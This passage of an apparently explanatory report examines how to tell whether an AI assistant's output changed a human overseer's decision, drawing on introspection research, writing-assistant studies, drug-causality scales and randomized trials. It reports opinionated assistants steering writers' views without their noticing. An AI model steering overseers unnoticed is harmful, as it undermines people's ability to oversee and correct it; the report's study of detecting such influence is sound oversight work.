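However, accuracy varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would do well, so an overseer who claims to know their own mind will not necessarily give a more accurate account. The task was also easier than answering a reviewer's question. The participants knew to pay attention to how they chose, all the attributes were on the screen, and they were describing a pattern across 100 choices. An overseer might correctly report that security matters most to them and still not know whether the summary made a security problem look minor.

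People can lose track of what they decided. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes an experiment in which people chose between two jams, tasted their choice again and explained why they had picked it. Sometimes the researchers secretly gave them the jam they had rejected. People missed the switch more than half the time and justified a choice they had not made. An overseer who approved a change might similarly defend the approval as their view all along. This is one more reason to record the overseer's first judgment.

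Asking overseers what they were thinking is safer than asking why they made a decision. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* notes that Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's accounts of why they did something much more than their accounts of what they were thinking and feeling. A reviewer could therefore ask "What worried you at 10:02?" and "What did you check after reading the summary?" If the overseer remembers checking the payment code, the log should show that they opened it. Ericsson and Simon, whom *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* presents as the main opponents of Nisbett and Wilson, also valued verbal reports as data to combine with other data.

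### Influence that writers did not notice

Studies of writing assistants provide more direct evidence about AI, because researchers can compare the influence people report with the effect on the whole group. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, set up to argue for one side.

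In a later survey, 45% of people who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. However, few users of either assistant agreed that it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. About 34% of people who probably shared the assistant's opinion agreed, compared with 20% of those who did not share it.

Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the influence. The survey alone doesn't establish this, because a difference of 10 percentage points could arise if only one person in ten changed their answer, and most of those who denied being influenced could then have been right. The effect on the posts was larger. People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone, which makes it more likely that some of the denials were wrong.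 The study also provides good evidence that people overlooked the assistant's bias. More than half of those who disagreed with it still called its suggestions balanced, although 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported its assigned side.

In a 2026 study, Bhat and colleagues used a similar assistant and the same topic. They interviewed 19 writers immediately after the task while replaying each session on screen. The writers generally felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One denied being influenced, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. After watching the replay, this writer acknowledged that the suggestions had steered toward fake news, mental health and harassment, which were not in the plan.

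In 1,291 logged sessions, the topics the assistant suggested strongly predicted the topics in the finished posts, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. This supports the interviews, because the suggestions seem to have influenced writers beyond the words they accepted. A replay could also help overseers by reminding them what they meant to do before the output appeared. But it could bias their accounts, since an interviewer who points to a highlighted suggestion is offering them a plausible cause.

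*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found that people can notice at least some influence. In the experiment, 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and ranked them again. For some participants, the AI adapted its arguments to their circumstances and values. This raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%, and these participants also reported feeling more influenced. But they did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. In the experiment with dilemmas, Rahman and colleagues likewise found that people's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities shifted. An overseer can therefore sincerely say "I don't really trust the assistant" and still have followed its advice.

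### Clinicians who said the AI had not misled them

The knee-scan study lets us compare clinicians' denials with paired readings of the same scans. After the test, the researchers interviewed 20 of the 40 clinicians, chosen at random. All 20 denied that the AI had misled them, and one explained that its mistakes were "obvious".

The paired readings suggest otherwise. The 40 clinicians had 132 misleading events, an average of 3.3 each, so few of the 20 are likely to have had none. Ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain all these events, so at least some of the 20 were probably mistaken, although we can't tell which.

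Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them that diagnoses with low confidence were unreliable. The warning may have made some clinicians more certain that they would catch any mistake. In the interviews, the clinicians reported only the AI's positive effects, so they were willing to admit its influence when it was helpful. A reviewer who asks only "Did the AI mislead you?" may get a denial from someone who would readily agree that it had affected their work.

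### Blaming the assistant

People can also exaggerate an assistant's influence. If the approved code change deletes customer data, the overseer can excuse the approval by pointing to the summary, which described the change as safe. An assessor can confirm from the log what the summary contained, but not that the overseer would otherwise have blocked the change.

The overseer may believe the excuse. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. The pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. For each answer, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244%. The students had no mistake to excuse, yet for some answers no student reported an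 influence, and for others many more reported one than had probably been influenced.

A company could calculate the same ratio for its assistant. Suppose overseers approve 120 of 200 changes without summaries and 140 of 200 similar changes with them, so the summaries added about 20 approvals. If overseers say that a summary persuaded them to approve in 50 cases, the ratio is 250%, and many of those claims are probably wrong. Even a ratio of 100% would not prove the claims right, because the 20 approvals that overseers attributed to a summary might not be the 20 that a summary caused.

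It helps to ask the overseer what settled the decision before anyone knows how it turned out. If the overseer says at 10:10 that the test results settled it, but says after an outage that the summary did, the outage may well have changed the explanation. The first answer could still be wrong, since test results are a respectable reason to give, but the overseer gave it before there was an outage to explain.

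## Scoring a case with a Naranjo-style scale

The reviewer of the software case must now combine the times in the log, the return to "block" two weeks later, the colleague's message and the overseer's own explanation into a verdict. Drug reviewers often use the Naranjo scale for this, and its ten questions can be rewritten to cover advice. Nobody has validated such a version, so its scores are only illustrative, but trying it on a case shows where the method works and where it goes wrong.

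### Ten questions about a drug

*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) presents a simple questionnaire meant to work for many kinds of reaction. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "do not know", and "do not know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
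| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it come back when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it come back when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the blood or another fluid? | +1 | 0 |
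| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this drug or a similar one before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful". The patient whose lip swelled on spironolactone scored 6, which is "probable". Those points could have come from the timing (2), recovery after stopping the drug (1), the absence of another cause (2) and the visible swelling (1).

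Gallagher and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that nobody had justified the weights or the cut-offs. It seems sensible to give more weight to a reaction that comes back than to one that goes away, but no published evidence shows that it should count exactly twice as much.

### The same questions about advice

| Question about advice | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| 1. Have studies established that this kind of advice changes this kind of decision? | Yes, if "this kind" is narrow enough |
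| 2. Did the judgment change after the overseer saw the output? | Yes |
| 3. Did the overseer return to the first judgment when a reviewer hid the output? | Weakly |
| 4. Did the judgment change again when the overseer saw the output again? | Not for the same case |
| 5. Could something else have changed the judgment on its own? | Yes |
| 6. Did the judgment also change after an empty message? | With a new meaning |
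| 7. Is there proof that the overseer read the output? | With a new meaning |
| 8. Did more advice, or more forceful advice, have a larger effect? | With a new meaning |
| 9. Has similar advice changed this overseer's decisions before? | Only if someone has established that it did |
| 10. Does a record confirm that the judgment changed? | Yes |

A reviewer could give every case the point for Question 1, because experiments have established that AI advice can change people's decisions. The question would be more informative if it asked about this assistant and this type of decision. If an overseer had rated eight pairs of code changes and favored the change with the summary in all eight, the reviewer would have a good reason to answer "yes".

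In question 7, proof that the overseer read the summary replaces the level of the drug in the blood. Proof of reading is weaker evidence because an overseer can read a summary without being persuaded by it, whereas a toxic blood level shows that the patient had enough of the drug to do harm.

For question 8, the dose is the amount or force of the advice. More advice, or more forceful advice, may not have a larger effect. A longer summary gives the overseer more to doubt, and a forceful one may provoke resistance, as with the writer who pushed back against an assistant's suggestion. A "no" would therefore be weak evidence that the advice had no effect. A reviewer also cannot vary the dose in a decision that the overseer has already made.

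For question 6, the placebo could be a panel that looks like the assistant's summary but contains no recommendation. Gallagher and colleagues dropped the placebo question from their tool because patients rarely receive placebos outside clinical trials. A software team could show this panel much more easily, but the scoring would need to change. The Naranjo scale deducts a point if the reaction also appears with a placebo, since the drug's ingredients then seem unnecessary. With advice, the deduction makes sense only if the reviewer wants to know whether the wording persuaded the overseer.

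Answers to questions 3 and 4 are less reliable because the overseer remembers the output and may want to defend the decision. Question 4 does not work at all when the same case is reused, because an overseer who has approved a change with the summary, blocked it without the summary and now sees the summary again can easily guess what the reviewer is testing.

To answer question 9, the reviewer has to assume part of what they are trying to find out. An earlier reversal counts as a similar reaction only if advice caused it, and usually nobody has checked whether it did.

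### The software case scores 6

Studies of AI advice give the software case 1 point, and the order of events gives 2. The overseer went back to "block" with the summary hidden, for another point. Nobody showed the summary again, tried an empty message or varied the advice, so questions 4, 6 and 8 score 0. The colleague's message could explain the reversal on its own, which costs a point. A lenient reviewer accepts the opening of the summary at 10:04 as proof of reading and counts the two similar reversals from the month before, for 1 point each. The log of both judgments gives the last point:

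1 + 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6

The software case scores 6, which is "probable" on the scale. The swollen lip also scored 6, although the doctors found no other cause for the swelling and the software case has an obvious alternative cause.

If the colleague had sent no message and the reviewer could find no other explanation, question 5 would score +2 instead of −1, and the total would be 9, or "definite". A message that could explain the whole change lowers the total by only three points. A much less likely explanation would lower it by the same amount, because question 5 is only about whether another cause could have been enough. Gallagher and colleagues note that the original wording makes it difficult to answer "no". Answering "no" is even harder for a decision, since the overseer might always have changed their mind after a second look.

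Written definitions of the categories would give more cautious verdicts. Before using their scale, Naranjo and colleagues had raters classify reactions with such definitions. A "probable" reaction was one that the patient's known condition could not reasonably explain, and a "definite" one had to reappear on re-exposure. By analogy, the colleague's message would rule out "probable" in the software case. Without the message, the case would still not be "definite", because nobody showed the overseer the summary again.

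Under the WHO-UMC categories, the software case would also be only "possible". *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo* (Mittal, 2015) found a similar difference when assessors applied both methods to 200 drug reports. The methods disagreed on 24 reports, all of which were rated "probable" on the Naranjo scale and "possible" under the WHO method.

### Five points for almost any reversal

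A larger problem is that good logging would produce high scores for reversals the assistant did not cause. Suppose a company's software always shows the summary before it accepts a final decision, and records when the overseer opens the summary. An engineer first records "block", opens the summary, and then approves because of something they noticed in the code. This case gets 1 point for earlier studies, 2 for timing, 1 for proof of reading and 1 for the record of the change, for a total of 5, which is enough for "probable".

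Every reversal in this company would get the same five points whether or not the summary had any effect, so these points cannot help distinguish the two cases. In Bayesian terms, the four answers have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The questions are more useful for drugs because the answers vary more. Some patients fall ill before they take the drug, and few have toxic levels of it in their blood.

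A reviewer who does not look for other causes will also tend to give higher scores. Answering "do not know" to question 5 leaves the total at 5. If the reviewer finds another plausible cause, the total falls to 4, which is "possible".

The scale gives too little weight to the record of the change. If the overseer had not written "block" at 10:02, the software case would lose the point for question 10 and could still score 5, but nobody could show that the overseer's judgment had changed. A reviewer would do better to require an earlier record before scoring a case than to count it as one point out of thirteen.

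When a patient takes several drugs, Naranjo and colleagues recommend scoring each one and treating the drug with the highest score as the most likely cause. Scored the same way, the colleague's message gets 1 point because passing tests are a well-known reason to approve a change, 2 for timing, 1 for proof that it was read and 1 for the log. It loses 1 because the summary is an alternative cause. Its total is 4, compared with 6 for the summary.

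The summary's two extra points come from the second review and the earlier reversals. But the reviewer hid only the summary, and searched the logs only for reversals that followed a summary. If the reviewer had investigated the message as thoroughly, it might also have scored 6. The comparison favors whichever possible cause the reviewer has investigated more. It also assumes a single cause, but the approval may have needed both the summary and the message.

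### How well assessors agree about drugs

The main reason to use a scale is that different assessors should reach the same verdict. Naranjo and colleagues tested theirs on 63 published case reports. Two physicians and four pharmacists first classified the cases using the written definitions, and the kappa between pairs of raters was only 0.21 to 0.37. Six weeks later the same people scored the same cases with the questionnaire, and kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86.

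Later assessors have agreed with each other less. Gallagher and colleagues had seven assessors use the Naranjo scale on 40 suspected reactions in children admitted to hospital, and kappa was 0.45. On another 40 cases it was 0.44. Mouton and colleagues cite two other studies in which assessors agreed with each other about equally well whether they used the Naranjo scale or expert judgment. They suggest the scale may not work as well for people unfamiliar with it, or for cases with less information than a published report.

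Missing information is common. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time. These answers lower the total, but the cut-offs stay the same. Some of the children in Gallagher and colleagues' study had repeated fevers with low white blood cell counts during chemotherapy. The investigators unanimously considered these reactions definite, but the scores did not reach the 9 points required for that category.

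In the software case, three unanswered questions reduce the highest possible total from 13 to 9, so a single unfavorable answer rules out "definite". The tool described in *A tailor-made approach for causality assessment for ADR reports* (2018) leaves out questions with missing information. That avoids the penalty, but a verdict based on four answers could look as firm as one based on nine.

Gallagher and colleagues responded by turning the questions into a flowchart, the Liverpool tool. Its users judge how likely another cause is, and treat an earlier reaction to the same drug as equivalent to a positive rechallenge. On the first 40 cases, which the team had also used to design the tool, kappa was 0.48, hardly better than with the Naranjo scale. On the second 40 it was 0.60. The team could not fully explain the improvement, though practice may have contributed.

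The assessors also reached very different verdicts with the two tools. In the first set, the seven of them made 280 assessments with each tool and chose "definite" 8 times with the Naranjo scale and 125 times with the flowchart. The patients and the assessors were the same, so the difference came from the rules for combining the evidence.

### A fair test of two methods

Mouton and colleagues compared the Liverpool tool, a flowchart, with the WHO-UMC categories. For each case, they randomly chose two of their four raters to use the flowchart, and the other two used the WHO-UMC categories. No rater judged the same case twice, so a rater's first verdict could not influence a second, and the study needed no washout period between assessments. The two raters using the WHO-UMC categories agreed in 34 of 48 cases, compared with 22 of 48 for the two using the flowchart.

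The flowchart may have done worse because its branches can skip some of the evidence. In about half of the assessments, raters never reached the questions on rechallenge and earlier reactions. All four raters also reported that it steered them toward "probable" when they considered a case definite. But they were used to judging cases without an algorithm and had only brief training on the flowchart, so the comparison may understate how well experienced users would agree.

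The raters also differed in habit, with one tending to choose "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely", whichever method they used. Most of the disagreement over the flowchart came from two questions that require judgment: how likely it was that a disease had caused the event, and whether objective evidence supported the drug as the cause. Clinicians and pharmacists answered these differently. Naranjo and colleagues had also found the most disagreement over alternative causes, with pharmacists more likely to answer "do not know".

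Professional background could matter just as much in the software case. An engineer might consider a passed test a good reason to approve the change, while a psychologist might put more weight on a persuasive summary. Assessors could reduce such differences by agreeing on examples beforehand, but their ratings would then match partly because they had learned the same convention. Mouton and colleagues mention the criticism that seeking agreement suppresses disagreement that is itself informative. If two careful reviewers reach "probable" and "unlikely" from the same log, the log is probably not enough to settle whether the assistant changed the decision.

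How cases are selected also affects the verdicts. Gallagher and colleagues' assessors hardly ever chose "unlikely", because the cases were already suspected drug reactions. Mouton and colleagues screened much more broadly, and "unlikely" was the most common verdict with both tools. A company that reviews only the reversals its staff find suspicious could get mostly "probable" verdicts, even if its assistant rarely changes anyone's mind.

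### Agreement does not make a verdict correct

Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that raters who agree "could also all be wrong". They had no definite standard for deciding which events a drug had caused, so they compared the raters' verdicts with the consensus of three experts and found a kappa between 0.64 and 0.71. But all three experts were among the paper's authors, and they had used the same conventional categories that produced so much disagreement among the raters.

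Later comparisons have a similar weakness. For liver injuries, *Vaccine-Related Autoimmune Hepatitis* cites a sensitivity of 54% for the Naranjo scale when measured against RUCAM. The scale missed nearly half of the cases that RUCAM attributed to a drug. RUCAM is more specialized and may well be better, but it also relies on points chosen by experts.

Abuzgaia and Rieder tested the Naranjo scale and the Liverpool tool more independently, by comparing their scores with laboratory results and other objective findings in 529 patients' charts. But no laboratory test can show what an overseer would have decided without a summary.

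In a hypothetical company, the assistant's summaries have no effect, and engineers reverse their decisions for other reasons. Two assessors review 100 reversals and give each one the five points described above. They agree on every case and are wrong every time. Kappa would not reveal the error. It is undefined when both assessors put every case in the same category, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 100%.

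The company could test for false positives by collecting reversals from engineers who had no access to the assistant. Someone would add a summary to each case file, timed just before the reversal, and assessors would score the files without knowing which were altered. Every "probable" or "definite" verdict on an altered file would be a mistake. This would test the scale against a known answer, which is rarely possible with drugs, but it would not show how often the assessors miss a real influence.

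### Fewer questions, better weights or no total

Shortening the scale is one way to improve it. *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm*, a study based on a large Japanese database, found that questions 2 to 5 alone identified likely drug reactions about as well as all ten. These questions cover timing, withdrawal, re-exposure and other causes.

A shorter scale would suit advice better, because it drops three of the four questions that gave almost every reversal its five points. With the original weights, the software case would score 2 for timing, 1 for withdrawal, 0 for re-exposure and −1 for the colleague's message. The total of 2 doesn't fall into a category, because the cut-offs were set for the full scale. But the four answers still describe the evidence quite well. The withdrawal is evidence that the summary changed the decision, the message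 is evidence against that, and nobody has tried re-exposure.

The drug company Roche tried to improve the weights with MONARCSi, a modified Naranjo scale with nine features. Its weights come from a survey of 65 safety professionals at the company, and a formula converts the weighted total into a probability. *Comparison of the MOdified NARanjo Causality Scale (MONARCSi)* (Comfort, Donzanti and colleagues, 2022) describes its earlier results as high agreement between raters, moderate sensitivity and high specificity. These results were judged against previous reviews by established methods, so they show how well the tool reproduces expert opinion.

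Surveying assessors of AI advice in this way would be premature. Drug safety staff have at least seen many cases, including some in which later studies settled whether the drug was harmful. People who review decisions seldom find out whether an assistant changed one, so their weights would mostly reflect their assumptions about persuasion. For example, they might give a quick approval heavy weight, although it is weak evidence that the assistant changed the decision.

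The Dx3 approach is named for the three dispositions it assesses: the drug's tendency to cause the event, the patient's vulnerability to it, and the way the two interact in this patient. The assessor grades the evidence for each and explains the reasoning, but does not add up a total or have to choose a word such as "probable". A patient's vulnerability does not automatically count as evidence against the drug being a cause, since the event might not have happened without the drug.

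This suits decisions with more than one cause. In the software case, the reviewer could record that the assistant's summaries have swayed other engineers, that this overseer was already wavering, and that the overseer went back to "block" without the summary. On the Naranjo scale, the wavering would count as an alternative cause and lower the score by a point. In Dx3, it could help explain how the summary worked.

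Dx3 has its own weakness when applied to advice. It ranks a plausible mechanism above a statistical correlation as evidence of what a drug tends to do. Laboratory work may be able to test a drug's mechanism, such as how the liver breaks down a chemical. For advice, plausible mechanisms are too easy to invent. We could say that a confident summary reassured the overseer or that it made them suspicious, and either explanation would sound reasonable after the fact.

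### AI systems that score drug cases

The US Food and Drug Administration received more than two million adverse event reports in 2025, up from about 780,000 in 2011. Algarvio and colleagues expect AI to make causality assessment faster and more objective, and researchers have begun testing language models on the Naranjo questions.

*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models trained on medical texts on 150 reports. The best combination of model and prompt put about 63% of cases in the same Naranjo category as the experts. With a WHO procedure in place of the Naranjo questions, the same model and prompt matched the experts' category in only 23% of cases. The models also tended to give confident answers where experts chose "unknown".

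A larger general model had the same problem. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* tested GPT-5.2, since superseded, on 723 reports. Experts gave no points for timing in 99% of cases because the reports lacked treatment dates, but the model often gave 2 points, inferring from the rest of the report that the drug had come first. Its final category matched the experts' in 45% of cases.

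Agreement rose to 72% after the researchers adjusted the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. They chose the setting for each case using a measure that included agreement with the experts' scores, so the 72% figure does not show how well the model would do on a case that no expert had scored.

In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) divided the work among four AI agents. One searched the medical literature, one checked the drug's label, one looked for objective evidence and one assessed the case as a whole. The final categories matched the experts' for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs, with a kappa of 0.587.

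Agreement on individual questions looks better than it is. On five of the questions, the experts and the new system gave 0 points to every pair, usually because the reports lacked the information. On alternative causes, the question that matters most in the software case, agreement was 85.4% but kappa was only 0.269, because most pairs got the same answer and the raters would often have matched by chance.

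A junior assessor, not the AI agents, chose the scores after reading the agents' reasoning. The same person appears to have scored the cases for the expert reference, which a senior colleague then reviewed. If so, some of the agreement may reflect one person's consistency or memory. Lopez and colleagues accordingly present the system as support for experts, not a replacement.

### Using AI to judge the influence of AI

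The junior assessor in that study was in the same position as an overseer, because they read an AI system's output and then made a judgment. If a company used such a system to investigate its own assistant, the system could also change the assessor's verdict. A second assessor might then have to investigate that verdict, and if they used the same kind of system, the same question would arise about theirs.

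If the model that wrote the summary also assesses the case, it may repeat its mistake of calling the code change safe. It could then conclude that any sensible engineer would have approved the change without help, and so underestimate the summary's influence. A different model would help only if it did not make the same mistake.

Some uses are less risky. An AI system can collect the times from several logs or list the files that the overseer reopened, and a person can check the results against the originals. For questions that require judgment, the assessor could record a score before seeing the AI's, as an overseer does under staged disclosure. The company could then see how often the AI's reasoning changes assessors' verdicts, and in which direction.

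### Sharing causality between a person and an AI

Human assessors may also have a bias that drug reviewers do not, because the AI and its human overseer can both look like agents who made a choice. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American adults to read short stories in which a person and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, and to rate from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses.

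In the version closest to advice, the AI told a person to make money by hacking accounts, and the person did so. Participants gave the person an average rating of about 83 and the AI about 57. When the roles were reversed, the person still got the higher rating, 82 compared with 62. When the AI told the person only to make money and the person chose to hack, the ratings were 92 for the person and 25 for the AI.

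Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without the person and without the AI. When the AI had told the person to hack, the two estimates did not differ significantly, yet participants considered the person more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people attribute more causality to whoever seems to have acted autonomously.

If assessors think in the same way, they will underestimate an assistant's influence on a decision that a person formally made. They may dismiss the summary as only text on a screen because the overseer approved the code change. Under WHO's definition, the overseer's freedom to reject the change doesn't affect whether the summary was a cause.

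The experiment is only indirect evidence about assessors. Its participants had no training in causality assessment, the stories involved a crime, and the AI gave an instruction that a person would normally refuse. Participants also judged who caused the losses, a question easily confused with who deserves blame. Someone who reviews a routine approval may find these questions easier to separate, at least if nothing has gone wrong.

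The wording of an assessment form could reduce this bias. Assessors who are asked "Did the assistant cause the approval?" may try to divide responsibility between a person and a machine. It would be better to ask them "Would this overseer have approved the change at 10:09 without the summary?", which is about the decision nobody observed. Assessors should answer before they learn how the change turned out, just as the overseer decided before knowing.

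## Randomized comparisons of decisions with and without the assistant

Nobody can observe what the overseer would have decided at 10:09 without the summary. But researchers can observe how overseers decide without summaries over many decisions, if the cases that come with a summary are chosen at random.

Suppose a company tosses a coin for each of 2,000 code changes and shows the overseer the assistant's summary only if it lands heads. Overseers approve 70% of the changes with a summary and 60% of those without. Some of these decisions involve a deadline, a tired overseer or a message from a colleague, but the coin toss doesn't depend on them, so such cases should be about equally common in both groups. The company therefore doesn't have to identify the rival explanations. The groups can still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate by how much. Here, the 95% confidence interval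 for the difference in approval rates runs from about 6 to 14 percentage points.

The difference estimates the average effect of showing the output:

average effect = share approved with the output shown − share approved with it hidden

This 10-point effect is the effect of showing a summary, whether or not anyone reads it. If overseers open only half of the summaries they are shown, and an unopened summary has no effect, the average effect in the cases where they open one is 10 / 0.5 = 20 points. Comparing overseers who opened the summary with those who didn't could give the wrong figure, because wavering overseers may be more likely to open it.

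### Separate groups, or the same people twice

In the simplest design, some overseers always work with the assistant and others always work without it. This measures the effect of giving people access to the assistant. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of this kind in which physicians with access to GPT-4, an older language model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. Chance could easily explain the difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians had good advice available but, on average, gained little from it.

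The unaided group never sees the assistant, so its members can't learn from it. But if each group has only ten overseers, one unusually strict person can noticeably change the result.

What the unaided group does also matters. The same review describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard double reading. The AI-supported procedure also cut the reading workload by 44%, so the trial compared two ways of organizing screening and didn't isolate how the AI's output affected one radiologist's judgment.

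In a crossover, the same people judge the same cases with and without the output, as in the knee-scan study. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but it needs a washout. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. The researchers randomly divided the scans into two sets. In the first session, the radiologists saw the AI's marks on only one set. After a washout of at least four weeks, they read all the scans again, this time with the marks on the other set only. Any change between sessions, such as growing familiarity with the task, would therefore affect both conditions.

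Half of the scans had at least one false alarm, a harmless structure that the software had marked as an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues compared how the radiologists rated those structures with and without the mark. They also measured specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom a radiologist cleared.

| Radiologists | Rated a false alarm "certainly not" an aneurysm: AI hidden | AI shown | Specificity: AI hidden | AI shown |
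|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| All | 56 of 90 | 40 of 90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The ratings show that the false alarms made the inexperienced radiologists much more suspicious, although overall specificity was the same with and without AI. Specificity can miss such a shift because it treats "certainly not" and "probably not" as the same answer. Specificity also fell for the inexperienced group and rose for the other two, although each of these changes was small enough to be chance. The inexperienced radiologists also benefited from the software, finding all the real aneurysms with it and only 69% without it.

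Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. If they did so, the AI would have changed their decision without changing their opinion. They could truthfully tell an interviewer that the AI had not persuaded them. A randomized comparison would still count this as an effect because it measures what people decide.

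### Bail decisions in a Wisconsin court

Researchers can also randomize each decision separately, so that the same person sees the output in some cases and not in others. This shows how the output affects a person's decisions in ordinary work when they have it only part of the time. The best-known example comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the defendant on a signed promise to return to court.

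The algorithm in this trial, the Public Safety Assessment, is a simple formula, much older than today's AI assistants. It uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a second set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the court randomized whether the judge saw this output. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job or family.

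*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases with the recommendation hidden and 25.6% with it shown. Showing the recommendation appears to have made no difference to how often the judge required cash bail.

### How a zero average can hide changes

The average effect can be zero even if the assistant changes many decisions, as long as about as many change in one direction as in the other. In a hypothetical example, two companies each review 100 code changes, and we can see what every decision would be with and without the assistant.

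| Decision with summary hidden → shown | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| approve → approve | 60 | 40 |
| reject → reject | 40 | 20 |
| reject → approve | 0 | 20 |
| approve → reject | 0 | 20 |
| **Approved with summary hidden** | **60** | **60** |
| **Approved with summary shown** | **60** | **60** |

A randomized trial would give the same result in both companies, apart from chance. In company A the summaries never change a decision, and in company B they change 40 out of 100. The average effect is only the difference between two shares:

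average effect = share changed to "approve" − share changed to "reject"

A researcher can recover some of the hidden changes by splitting the cases according to what the assistant recommended. This requires a recommendation for every case, including those where the overseer never sees it. The Wisconsin researchers had one for each arrest, and the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published split as follows.

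| Algorithm's recommendation | Cash bail with recommendation hidden | Cash bail with recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

Showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation made cash bail less common when the algorithm recommended release and more common when it recommended cash bail. These shifts almost cancelled out, so the overall share of people who had to post bail barely changed. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it, with a standard error of 2.0. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the recommendation probably did change some decisions.

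The 5.6-point figure is also a net result, the share of decisions that moved toward the recommendation minus the share that moved away. If the judge sometimes reacted against the algorithm, more than 5.6% of decisions changed.

The changes mostly went in one direction in a later trial of the same instrument in four Utah counties, this time randomized by defendant. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges released people without cash bail in about 18.3% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and 23.6% when it was shown.

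The direction of the disagreements probably explains much of the contrast. The Utah judges were far harsher than the algorithm. When they couldn't see its recommendation, they required cash bail where it recommended release in 52.7% of all cases, and did the reverse in only 5.0%, so following it more often nearly always meant releasing more people. The Wisconsin judge disagreed with the algorithm in both directions, so following it more often meant more bail in some cases and less in others. The Utah judges also decided from files, without a hearing, and may have given the recommendation more weight because they had less other information.

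### Whether the changed decisions were better

A company may also want to know whether its assistant improves decisions, which is harder to measure in court than whether it changes them because of the selective labels problem. We can see whether someone the judge releases commits a new crime, but if the judge requires cash bail, we can't see what that person would have done after an unconditional release, so we can't tell whether the bail was necessary.

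Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomization gets around part of this problem. Suppose 70% of the people in each group would stay out of trouble if released, although nobody knows this figure. With the recommendation hidden, the judge releases people who then stay out of trouble in 50% of all cases. With it shown, the share is 54%. The rest of the 70% faced bail unnecessarily:

(70% − 54%) − (70% − 50%) = −4 percentage points

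The unknown 70% cancels out because a random split makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Researchers can therefore estimate how much unnecessary bail rose or fell without knowing how common it was. The calculation assumes that the recommendation affects defendants' behavior only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their risk scores and this changed how they behaved.

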